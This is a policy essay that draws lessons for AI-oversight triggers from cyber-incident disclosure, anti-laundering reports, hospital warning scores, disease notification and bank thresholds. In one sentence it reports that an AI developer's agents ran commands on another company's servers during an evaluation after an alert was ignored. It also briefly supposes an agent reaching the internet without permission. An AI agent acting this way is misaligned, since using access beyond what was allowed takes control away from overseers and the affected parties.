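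Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories to verify the figures. Regular publication should make warnings less disruptive, because a rise from 1.8 to 2.0 in a quarterly figure is less of a shock than a sudden declaration. The schedule also stops a company from choosing a convenient time to disclose.

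Anthropic's response to the evidence has been moderate. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If it is wrong to expect faster progress, it will have lost some weeks, which is expensive for a company of its size but recoverable.

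### Cyber incidents: public reports and staged ones

Companies have faced the same choice for longer with computer break-ins, and two large jurisdictions have handled it differently. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a material cyber incident to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

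The SEC evidently expected companies to judge whether an incident was material before disclosing it, but several disclosed first. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both used Item 1.05 to report intrusions into their email systems, while telling investors that the incidents had not materially affected their operations and that they had not determined that a material financial effect was likely. Disclosing early was sensible for each company. An unnecessary filing took a few hours of lawyers' time and perhaps lowered the share price for a day, while a late one could bring an investigation, so C in the formula was small next to L.

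Investors could no longer assume that an incident reported under Item 1.05, which is headed "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", was material. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. They could report others voluntarily under a different item, such as Item 8.01, and file under Item 1.05 later if they decided the incident was material. Gerding stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure.

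This was a simple and sensible fix, because it kept the early information and labelled it correctly. Companies used Item 8.01 more afterwards, but relabelling a filing doesn't improve its content. When the law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the first year of filings in late 2024, it found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact.

The rule lets a company delay disclosure if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T used this exception in 2024 after thieves stole call records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The company learned of the theft in April and disclosed it in July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. In May 2025 five American banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, but the petition did not suspend the rule. The associations argued that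 it forced companies to disclose attacks while they were still repairing the damage, and that ransomware gangs used the threat of disclosure to pressure victims.

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of essential and important services, requires staged reports to national authorities instead. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, but at that point it only has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours it must send a first assessment of the incident's severity, and within a month of that a final report with the probable cause.

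| Rule | Who receives the first notice | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | The public | The company decides that the incident is material | 4 business days |
| NIS2 | National authority | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | The model meets the compute threshold, or the developer knows it will | 2 weeks |

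NIS2 can require a warning so quickly because the warning need contain very little and isn't automatically made public. Under the directive, notifying also does not by itself increase a company's liability. All of this lowers C. The reporting duty covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that have, so a company cannot wait for the damage before reporting.

NIS2 has been slow to take effect. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. By May 2025 it was still pressing 19 of them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports due under NIS2 and several other EU laws, because a company can have to report much the same facts about one break-in to several authorities. AI developers could face similar duplication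 if one incident falls under both cybersecurity law and the AI Act.

### When too many warnings arrive

Even when early notices are easy to give, somebody has to read them, and the break-even formula leaves out that work. Banks are the best-studied example. They must report transactions they suspect of involving money laundering, and they face fines if they fail to report one that does. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2011) modelled what happens as those fines rise.

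In the model, a bank sees a signal of how suspicious each transaction is, while the government sees only the bank's reports and uses them to choose what to investigate. A moderate fine makes the bank take care, but a very heavy one makes it report even transactions it considers almost certainly innocent, because reporting protects it from the fine. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

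The break-even formula gives a simplified version of the result. Let C be the bank's cost of filing a needless report, and let L now be the fine for missing a real case. Suppose the bank has 100 transactions that are each 50% likely to be laundering, 1,000 that are 5% likely and 10,000 that are 0.5% likely. Investigators have time for 100 reports and cannot tell from the forms which ones the bank thought most suspicious.

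| Fine (C = 1) | Bank reports above | Reports filed | Real cases among them | Real cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 99 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 150 | 1 |

Each increase in the fine adds real cases to the reports, but investigators find fewer of those cases. An official who counted only the reports, or even only the real cases among them, would think the higher fine had worked.

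Takáts found that American data fitted the model. Penalties and the number of reports both rose after the 2001 Patriot Act, but money-laundering prosecutions fell. Other things also changed in those years, so the penalties may not explain the whole fall. The number of reports has kept growing, and the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. A 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports at the banks that kept such records. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators may use a report without telling the bank, so the share they use is probably higher.

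Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee that banks pay for each report. The fee raises C, which gives banks a reason not to report transactions they barely suspect. American regulators have preferred to issue guidance. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that a cash transaction near the $10,000 reporting threshold is not by itself a reason to file, and that they need not document every decision not to file. Banks still had to report suspicious activity.

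AI regulators will receive far fewer notices than FinCEN, but they also have far fewer people to read them. A fee would work badly for AI incidents because the larger problem at present is that companies report too little. It would help more if every notice included the developer's estimate of the probability and severity of harm, since Takáts's bank does not tell the regulator how worried it is. An official with 200 notices and time for 20 could then start with the most serious. Developers would be tempted to understate both figures, so the regulator would need to compare them later with what happened, as with the sealed forecasts.

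## Evidence from hospitals, disease reporting and crisis forecasting

The error rates in the worked examples so far are invented, because nobody has measured real ones for AI models. Hospitals, health authorities and economists have measured error rates for their own rules. They eventually learn which patients died, which outbreaks spread and which banking systems failed, so they can check past records to see whether a rule would have picked out the right cases. The things they measure also don't usually change in response to the rule. For example, a patient's pulse doesn't depend on where the hospital sets its threshold.

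### Adding up vital signs

Nurses use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to decide when a patient on an ordinary ward needs a doctor. Britain's Royal College of Physicians published it in 2012. The nurse gives each of seven measurements 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds up the points. The highest possible total is 20, because receiving extra oxygen can score only 0 or 2. The table shows the scores for two invented patients.

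| Measurement | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 | 36.8°C | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 | 88 | 3 |
| Pulse | 88 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 3 |

The College advised hospitals to call a doctor for a total of 5 or more, and also for any single sign that scores 3:

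> call a doctor = total ≥ 5 OR any one sign scores 3

The first condition is a weighted score, and the second is a bypass criterion. Under this rule, a doctor sees both patients, even though B's total is well below A's.

### One extreme sign or a high total

*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tests whether patients like B are in as much danger as patients like A. It uses 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 stays at Portsmouth's hospitals in 2010 and 2011, and checks whether each set was followed within 24 hours by a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. At the time, Portsmouth required staff to call a doctor only for a total score of 6 or more, not for a single extreme sign, so the records mostly show what happens to patients with a single extreme sign without the bypass.

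| Rule | Escalations a day | Adverse events detected a day | Share of events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

The bypass would have increased escalations by 40% and detected events by 3%. With the total alone, doctors would have answered about 74 calls for each event detected. Each additional event detected with the bypass would have required nearly 1,000 more calls.

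Patients with one extreme sign and a low total were less ill on average. The next table gives each group's odds of an adverse event, compared with patients whose total was 5.

| Total | Any sign scoring 3? | Doctor called under the College's rule? | Odds of an adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes or no | Yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.54 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.41 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | No | 0.20 |

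The rule escalates patients whose total of 3 comes from one extreme sign but not patients whose total of 4 comes from several milder ones, even though the second group appears to be at higher risk (the difference was not statistically significant).

Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping the bypass but setting it at more extreme values, perhaps where the risk matches that of a total score of 5. Of the signs that can score 3, only a temperature of 35°C or lower carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and then only for cardiac arrest. Alternatively, they suggest checking patients who have a single score of 3 more often, without calling a doctor. Both ideas would suit an AI rule that escalates after one reported incident.

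The Portsmouth data may make patients with a single alarming reading look safer than they were. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and if one alarming reading worried them more than several mild ones, they may have treated those patients sooner. All the data came from one hospital trust, and several of the researchers had helped develop the predecessor of NEWS, which was designed around the total score. The College also based its bypass on clinical judgement, and few doctors would ignore a collapsing blood pressure because the other signs looked fine. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) keeps the single-sign condition but rates the risk as low to medium, one step below the rating for a total of 5 or 6.

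Detection also depended on the number of measurements. When Jarvis and colleagues used one randomly chosen set of vital signs from each stay, the total alone detected 70.5% of events, and adding the bypass raised this to 75.2%. When they used every set, about 21 per stay, the total alone detected 93.6%. The two calculations differ in other ways, but repeating the measurements seems to have helped far more than adding a criterion. Repetition helps because patients change from hour to hour. Retesting an AI model would likewise help if its developer keeps updating it, but much less if the model stays the same.

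*Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015) tested a simpler version of NEWS that only counts abnormal signs. The count was slightly less accurate than the standard, weighted NEWS, but none of the other scores compared did better. It might also reduce addition errors, but it could increase workload, possibly by a lot.

*Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients With and Without Infection* compared five scores on 1.5 million hospital stays in the United States. NEWS, a general score, predicted death better than scores designed for infection, even among patients with suspected infections. This is only mild evidence against the earlier argument that a general index is a poor way to find a specific danger, because the scores were tested on predicting death from any cause. A score designed for infection might still be better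 at finding infections.

Contrary to Jarvis and colleagues, *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* reports that a single-sign system outperformed NEWS, and attributes this partly to a lower activation threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients under almost any system, so both findings can be right, and the disagreement is over how many extra calls a hospital should accept.

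### When staff do not act

Finding the right patients helps only if someone then treats them. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the first randomised trial of medical emergency teams. In the trial, 12 Australian hospitals introduced a team that ward staff could call when a patient met set criteria, and 11 others carried on as before. The study compared the two groups over six months.

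| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with the new team | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Calls nearly tripled, but chance could easily explain the small difference in outcomes (p = 0.64). Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. A trigger that catches 94% of deteriorating patients, with staff acting on 30% of its alerts, helps about as many patients as one that catches 28% and always gets a response.

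The trial does not prove that the teams were useless. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, think it was probably too small. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in bad outcomes. But those outcomes were rarer than expected and the hospitals varied more, so the trial would have needed over 100 hospitals. Chrysochoou and Gunn also point out that, after the initial training, the investigators left each hospital to maintain its own system and did not check how well it was working. Neither writer is neutral, since their own medical centre had such a team and they believed it saved lives.

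Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across the two groups combined. Without the comparison hospitals, the investigators might well have credited the new teams with the improvement. An AI regulator that only compares incident counts before and after a new rule could wrongly credit the rule in the same way.

Later research has been no more encouraging. A 2021 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, concluded that early warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions, according to *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system*. So a score can predict deaths well without preventing many of them. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert two weeks before the company's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but they let the evaluation continue. Regulators should record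 what happened after each escalation as well as the number of escalations.

### Two answers out of four

International disease reporting uses a count with a bypass. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must ask four questions about a worrying event:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
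- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO without the questions:

> notify = one of the four listed diseases OR at least two "yes" answers

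The four questions are divided into eleven smaller ones, and a yes to any smaller question counts as a yes to the larger one. This makes the "two out of four" rule easier to meet than it sounds. The answers also overlap. Enquiries from foreign media count towards the fourth question, and journalists tend to enquire about serious or strange events, which the first two questions already cover.

The amendments that WHO's member states adopted in 2024 single out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. According to WHO, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025. A government must now work through the questions for any such cluster, but the cluster alone doesn't require it to escalate. AI law could take the same approach. If an agent reached the internet without permission, for example, the law could require its developer to write an assessment without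 requiring anyone to escalate.

### Do officials apply the rule the same way?

In 2009 Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, asked the national offices that handle these notifications to judge ten fictitious events. Offices in 142 countries replied, 74% of those invited. A panel of seven experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts agreed on it. By that standard five events required notification and four did not. Fewer than five experts agreed on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.

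The median office correctly notified four of the five events that the panel would have notified, and correctly held back two of the four that the panel would not have. Officials agreed about obvious cases, such as drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic, but divided almost evenly on the events that the panel would not have notified.

Sixty-four percent of the offices also broke the rule at least once, making a decision that contradicted their own answers to the four questions. This discretion improved the results. If every office had notified each event to which it had given two yes answers, the median office would have held back only one of the four harmless events instead of two, with no significant gain in sensitivity. However, the officials were answering a survey and faced no political pressure to conceal an outbreak.

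Ten made-up events can't establish an error rate. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real events from a list covering 1940 to 2004. One investigator applied the four questions to each event, using only what was known at the time. Three experts who did not see those decisions then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

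| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requires notification | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Rule does not require it | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

Sensitivity was 96% and the false-alarm rate was 62%. Of the events, 26% were of international concern. A positive result raised that chance only to 35% (the precision), while a negative result lowered it to 4%. Annex 2 is therefore good for ruling events out but poor for identifying the important ones, which is tolerable in a first filter. Edelstein and colleagues accept the false alarms as long as countries send few notifications, but warn that a larger volume could make them a burden.

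The study is partly circular because the experts' verdict depended on the same four criteria, assessed in hindsight. It could show that the investigator misjudged how serious an outbreak would become, but not that seriousness was a poor criterion. Seriousness was the hardest criterion to judge in advance. The investigator's answer matched the experts' for only 50% of events, compared with 96% for travel and trade restrictions. An AI rule that depends on whether an incident was "serious" is likely to have a similar problem.

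Governments can change their behaviour in response to the rule. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 of the national offices. Nearly all found Annex 2 useful, and 89% thought its 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. Countries, too, worry about harm from premature disclosure. When asked about contacting WHO early, 28% of the offices were concerned about unnecessary media attention and 18% about needless travel or trade restrictions.

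Even a sensitive rule misses events that the people applying it never hear about, and some offices also lacked access to relevant data. While 95% could get data on new influenza subtypes, only 29% could get data on radioactive spills. Haustein and colleagues cite an audit that found the offices were not yet a major source of early information for WHO. They think weak surveillance, slow communication within countries and politics are more likely causes than the wording of Annex 2.

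### Credit booms and banking crises

The clearest comparison of one signal with two comes from economics. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied 38 banking crises in a sample of 34 countries. Their main signal was the credit gap, the amount by which private credit as a share of national income exceeds its trend. If the trend is 100% of income and actual credit is 105%, the gap is 5 percentage points. They calculated each year's trend using only data that officials would have had by then. Their second signal was how far inflation-adjusted share prices had been above trend two years earlier.

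These are the results for crises within one year.

| Signal | Crises predicted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit gap above 4 points | 79% | About 18% |
| Share prices more than 40% above trend | 50% | About 15% |
| Both | 42% | Just under 5% |

Requiring both signals removed almost three quarters of the false alarms that credit alone produced, but also missed nearly half of the crises that credit alone predicted. If the two signals' false alarms had been independent, the combined rate would have been 18% × 15%, or 2.7%. The actual rate was nearly twice that, so a country with a harmless credit boom was more likely than average to have a harmless share boom too.

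Most alarms from the combined signal would still be false. Suppose the 38 crises fell in 1,000 country-years. Credit alone would predict 30 of them and raise about 173 false alarms, so 15% of its alarms would be correct. The two signals together would predict 16 crises and raise about 48 false alarms, so 25% would be correct. Similarly, *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England paper, found that up to 90% of its model's predictions of a banking crisis were false alarms over the period used to build the model, 1981 to 2005.

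Borio and Lowe also tried a third condition, a boom in investment. It lowered the share of crises predicted to 34% and hardly improved anything else, so they judged it not worth adding. They got better results by counting a warning as correct if a crisis followed within three years. The two signals together then predicted 55% of crises, and false alarms fell further.

The better rule depends on who uses it. Borio and Lowe suggested that bank supervisors might mind false alarms less than central banks would, because a central bank that raised interest rates to stop an imaginary crisis would face heavy criticism. The same reasoning supports attaching light duties to crude signals.

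### The test of 2008

A rule that fits past crises may fail on the next one. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, set the thresholds on data from 18 industrial countries for 1980 to 2003, then applied them to 2004 to 2008. They compared the original pair of signals with versions that included property prices, one of which mixed "and" with "or":

> warning = credit gap AND (share-price gap OR property-price gap)

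On the older data, the version with property prices performed about as well as the original. When Borio and Drehmann required each to predict at least three quarters of the crises with as little noise as possible, both predicted 77%, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. On the new data, the original gave no warning of the global financial crisis, while the version with property prices gave warnings for several countries, including the United States.

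This was only partly hindsight. In 2002 Borio and Lowe had already written that they would have preferred to use property prices, but used share prices because the property data were too limited. They had also noticed that their rule missed crises in South-East Asia and Latin America in which share prices were not central. Anyone designing an AI trigger should likewise record which signals they left out for lack of data, because the trigger may miss cases that those signals would have caught.

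Even with property prices, the rule did not work everywhere. Some banks lost money on foreign investments while their home economies had no boom, and signals from the home economy could not detect this. A laboratory whose danger comes from another company's model would pose the same problem. Property prices may also not stay useful. In EU data for 2008 to 2017, house-price growth looks like a weaker predictor than before, and a single indicator may do about as well.

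### Too few outcomes to calibrate on

Borio and Drehmann set their thresholds using only 13 crises, so predicting one more raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points. They warn that a computer search for the best threshold will always stop just short of missing another crisis, which makes the result look far more exact than it is. They advise policymakers to look at broad ranges.

The table shows how quickly certainty disappears as the number of bad outcomes falls. The last row is hypothetical.

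| Field | Bad outcomes with a known result | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, total of 5 or more | Over 1,000 | 94% | 92% to 95% |
| Disease events, Annex 2 | 46 | 96% | 85% to 99% |
| Banking crises, credit and share prices | 13 | 77% | 46% to 95% |
| AI models | 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |

If only three dangerous models were known and an AI trigger had caught all three, its true sensitivity could still be less than a third. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a regulator needs roughly 60 models that warranted escalation. If one model in ten does, the regulator must follow about 600 models until their outcomes are clear. Kumar and Manning forecast that only 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

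Adding signals makes the shortage of known cases worse. Someone who assigned a weight to each of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act could probably find weights that fit five or six known cases perfectly, but that fit would be almost no evidence that the weights would work on the next one.

Outcomes are also harder to judge in AI oversight than in hospitals, which know whether a patient died. If a regulator orders an audit, the developer repairs a weakness and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the escalation was unnecessary or prevented harm. This was much less of a problem in Portsmouth's records because the single-sign rule was not yet in force there. A regulator could similarly calculate a proposed trigger for a year before attaching any duties to it, though few governments would knowingly leave a dangerous model alone to make a study cleaner.

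Human bodies also change less over time than AI systems do. They work much as they did in 2010, so past patients are a fair guide to new ones, but evidence about the language models of 2024 may be of little use in judging the agents of 2026. Developers can also change their behaviour to stay under a threshold, which would alter the error rates after the law took effect, even if earlier measurements were correct.

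The numbers from these fields should therefore not go into an AI law, but regulators could use some of the methods now. The survey by Haustein and colleagues needed only ten short descriptions and people willing to judge them, with no data on outcomes. The European Commission could send descriptions of ten invented models to its own officials, the scientific panel and a few developers, and ask each of them to apply Annex XIII. The answers would show how often people disagree when applying the criteria, and which criteria they disagree on, but not whether the criteria are right.

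## Evidence from bank, platform and chip-export rules

Companies, unlike patients, can adjust the quantity a rule measures. A bank near a size threshold can reduce its assets before the day its regulator counts them, and a chip designer can slow down one part of a chip to stay under an export limit.

### Bank size and bank risk

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it identified these banks by size. Any bank group with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet higher standards for capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets it can sell quickly), undergo stress tests, and plan for its own orderly failure.

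*Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, argues against that line. It compares banks' assets with the score that international regulators use to identify global systemically important banks. The score is the average of five categories, each measured as the bank's share of the total for 75 large banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

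| | Northern Trust | PNC |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Under $150 billion | Over $250 billion |
| Size | 17 | 53 |
| Interconnectedness | 28 | 32 |
| Substitutability | 201 | 15 |
| Complexity | 9 | 68 |
| Cross-border activity | 23 | 3 |
| Score | 56 | 34 |

Substitutability measures how hard it would be to replace a bank's services. Northern Trust scores highly because it holds securities for other investors and processes payments. A $250 billion size threshold would cover PNC but not Northern Trust, although Northern Trust scores higher.

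Size is still a good guide to systemic importance among the largest banks. The country's six largest banks were all among the eight American banks on the global list. Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated* plots the office's figures and calls size "an excellent indicator of systemic risk". Size tracks the score partly because it makes up a fifth of the score and most of the other indicators are sums of money that grow with the bank. The extra indicators matter for the few banks, such as Northern Trust, that are more important than their size suggests.

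In 2018 Congress raised the line to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises large bank groups, apply the standards to groups above $100 billion. The Fed used that power in its 2019 "tailoring" rule, which sorts groups with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets them out. With A for assets and all amounts in billions of dollars:

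> Category I = on the global list
>
> Category II = A ≥ 700 OR cross-border activity ≥ 75
>
> Category III = A ≥ 250 OR short-term wholesale funding ≥ 75 OR nonbank assets ≥ 75 OR off-balance-sheet exposure ≥ 75
>
> Category IV = every other group with A ≥ 100

Short-term wholesale funding is, roughly, money that a bank may soon have to repay to other institutions and large depositors. Northern Trust's cross-border activity put it in Category II, one level above the larger PNC, so the new indicators did what the Office of Financial Research had wanted. But the indicators count only if a bank also has at least $100 billion in assets. The rules therefore stopped covering banks between $50 billion and $100 billion, which the old threshold had included, regardless of their risks.

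### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in that range in 2018. It served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as money poured into the industry. It put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. Management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

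The Federal Reserve has compared what SVB faced with what the earlier rules would have required.

| | Rules before 2018 | 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
| Liquidity coverage requirement | In full; SVB would have been about 9% short in December 2022 | None yet; a reduced version was due in late 2023 |
| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Counted, which would have cut capital by $1.9 billion | SVB could leave them out |

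The liquidity coverage requirement compares the assets a bank could quickly sell with the cash it might lose in 30 days of stress. One of the 2019 rule's indicators, short-term wholesale funding, did reflect SVB's growing risk. It passed $50 billion in December 2022, the level at which a Category IV bank must meet a reduced version of the requirement, set at 70%. But the reduced requirement would not have applied to SVB until the fourth quarter of 2023, more than six months after the bank failed, and by the Fed's figures SVB would have met it anyway.

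Before 2018, the full requirement applied to any bank with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB's foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020, so it would have met the second criterion. Escalation would have been correct, even though foreign exposure had little to do with the bank's collapse. The Fed cautions, however, that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the rule.

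SVB entered Category IV late because the rule uses average assets over four quarters. For a bank that grows steadily, this average trails the latest figure by one and a half quarters of growth. A bank with assets of $70 billion, $85 billion, $100 billion and $115 billion in successive quarters averages $92.5 billion, still below the $100 billion threshold. SVB's average passed $100 billion in June 2021, and transition periods then gave it more time to meet the higher standards.

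The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, which it published in April 2023 under Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, names four causes of the failure:

- SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks
- supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become
- when supervisors found problems, they did not make sure that SVB fixed them quickly enough
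- the 2019 rule and a less assertive supervisory policy lowered standards and slowed action

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, but the bank failed before they delivered it. They told reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. A standard measure, the ratio of core deposits to assets, had also made SVB's funding look stable. The measure excludes some unstable types of deposit, but it counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as stable.

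The fourth cause is in dispute. The Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published a separate review that September, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which emphasises the bank's growth, concentrated customers and uninsured deposits. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, points out that the inspector general blamed the 2018 changes only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a less assertive culture. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, says he had told supervisors to concentrate on interest-rate and liquidity risk, and that the 31 findings show they did not listen.

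It is also unclear whether the older liquidity rules would have helped. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that they were not necessarily designed to catch a problem like SVB's and would have treated some of the bank's assets and liabilities fairly favourably.

The argument has since become political. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, complained that Barr's report was the work of one board member, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. Bowman now holds Barr's former post, and ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that the Fed has hired an outside firm for a second review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as fast and limited in scope.

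American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* notes that Quarles has done work for the firm. Senators defended Barr's finding on tailoring in a letter to Bowman, which the Senate Banking Committee published. In another letter in July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the inspector general whether the new review was a waste of public money. By then the contractor had asked for an extension.

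Despite this dispute, the two 2023 reports both blame SVB's managers first. They also agree that supervision was too light while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, the range that the 2018 act removed from the stricter standards. The new indicators did not apply in that range, so they could not have helped there. Nobody can rerun the failure under the old rules, so how much each cause contributed will remain uncertain.

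AI companies can grow even faster than SVB did. Under California's SB 53, which uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a laboratory that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as a large frontier developer until January 2028. A trigger for AI oversight therefore needs recent figures and short transition periods.

### What banks do at year-end

Recent figures also have a weakness, because a company can prepare for the day of measurement. The global bank score relies largely on year-end data. A bank that scores 130 basis points or more must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rising by half a percentage point for each further 100 basis points over most of the scale. A bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets must therefore hold another €2.5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. It may be able to avoid this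 by letting some trades lapse in December and renewing them in January, a practice known as window dressing.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, and that those with more to gain reduce them further. An earlier paper, *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018), estimated the size of the effect from data on 97 euro-area banks. Scores fell by an average of 2.3 basis points in the last quarter of the year, and by an extra 11.6 basis points at the eight global banks. A drop of about 14 basis points changes the capital requirement only for a bank near a threshold, which gives such a bank a reason to lower its score.

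Banks' derivatives may fall at year-end for reasons other than the G-SIB score, because trading slows in late December and banks adjusted their year-end accounts long before the score existed. To separate these effects, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a threshold with banks further away, before and after the capital requirement began to apply in 2016. The two groups behaved similarly before the requirement applied, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their year-end derivatives significantly more.

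Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the yearly dip in derivatives, around half of the total, to the score. These are notional amounts, the sums on which the contracts' payments are calculated, so far less money is at risk. Derivatives make up only a fifteenth of the score, so if a bank holds 5% of the world total (500 basis points) and cuts its holding by a fifth, its score falls by less than 7 points.

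Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that some EU banks shrank enough at year-end to lower their requirements or stay off the global list altogether. Naylor and colleagues report that up to 13 banks lowered their requirements this way between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided the list. Because the score measures each bank's share of a total, these cuts also make banks that cannot easily shrink in December look more important than they are.

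The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, questions whether regulators have proved their case. Its members would have to do the extra measuring. Naylor and colleagues are less sure of their results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing. The evidence on derivatives is strong, and the data for American banks show the same sharp dip at year-end.

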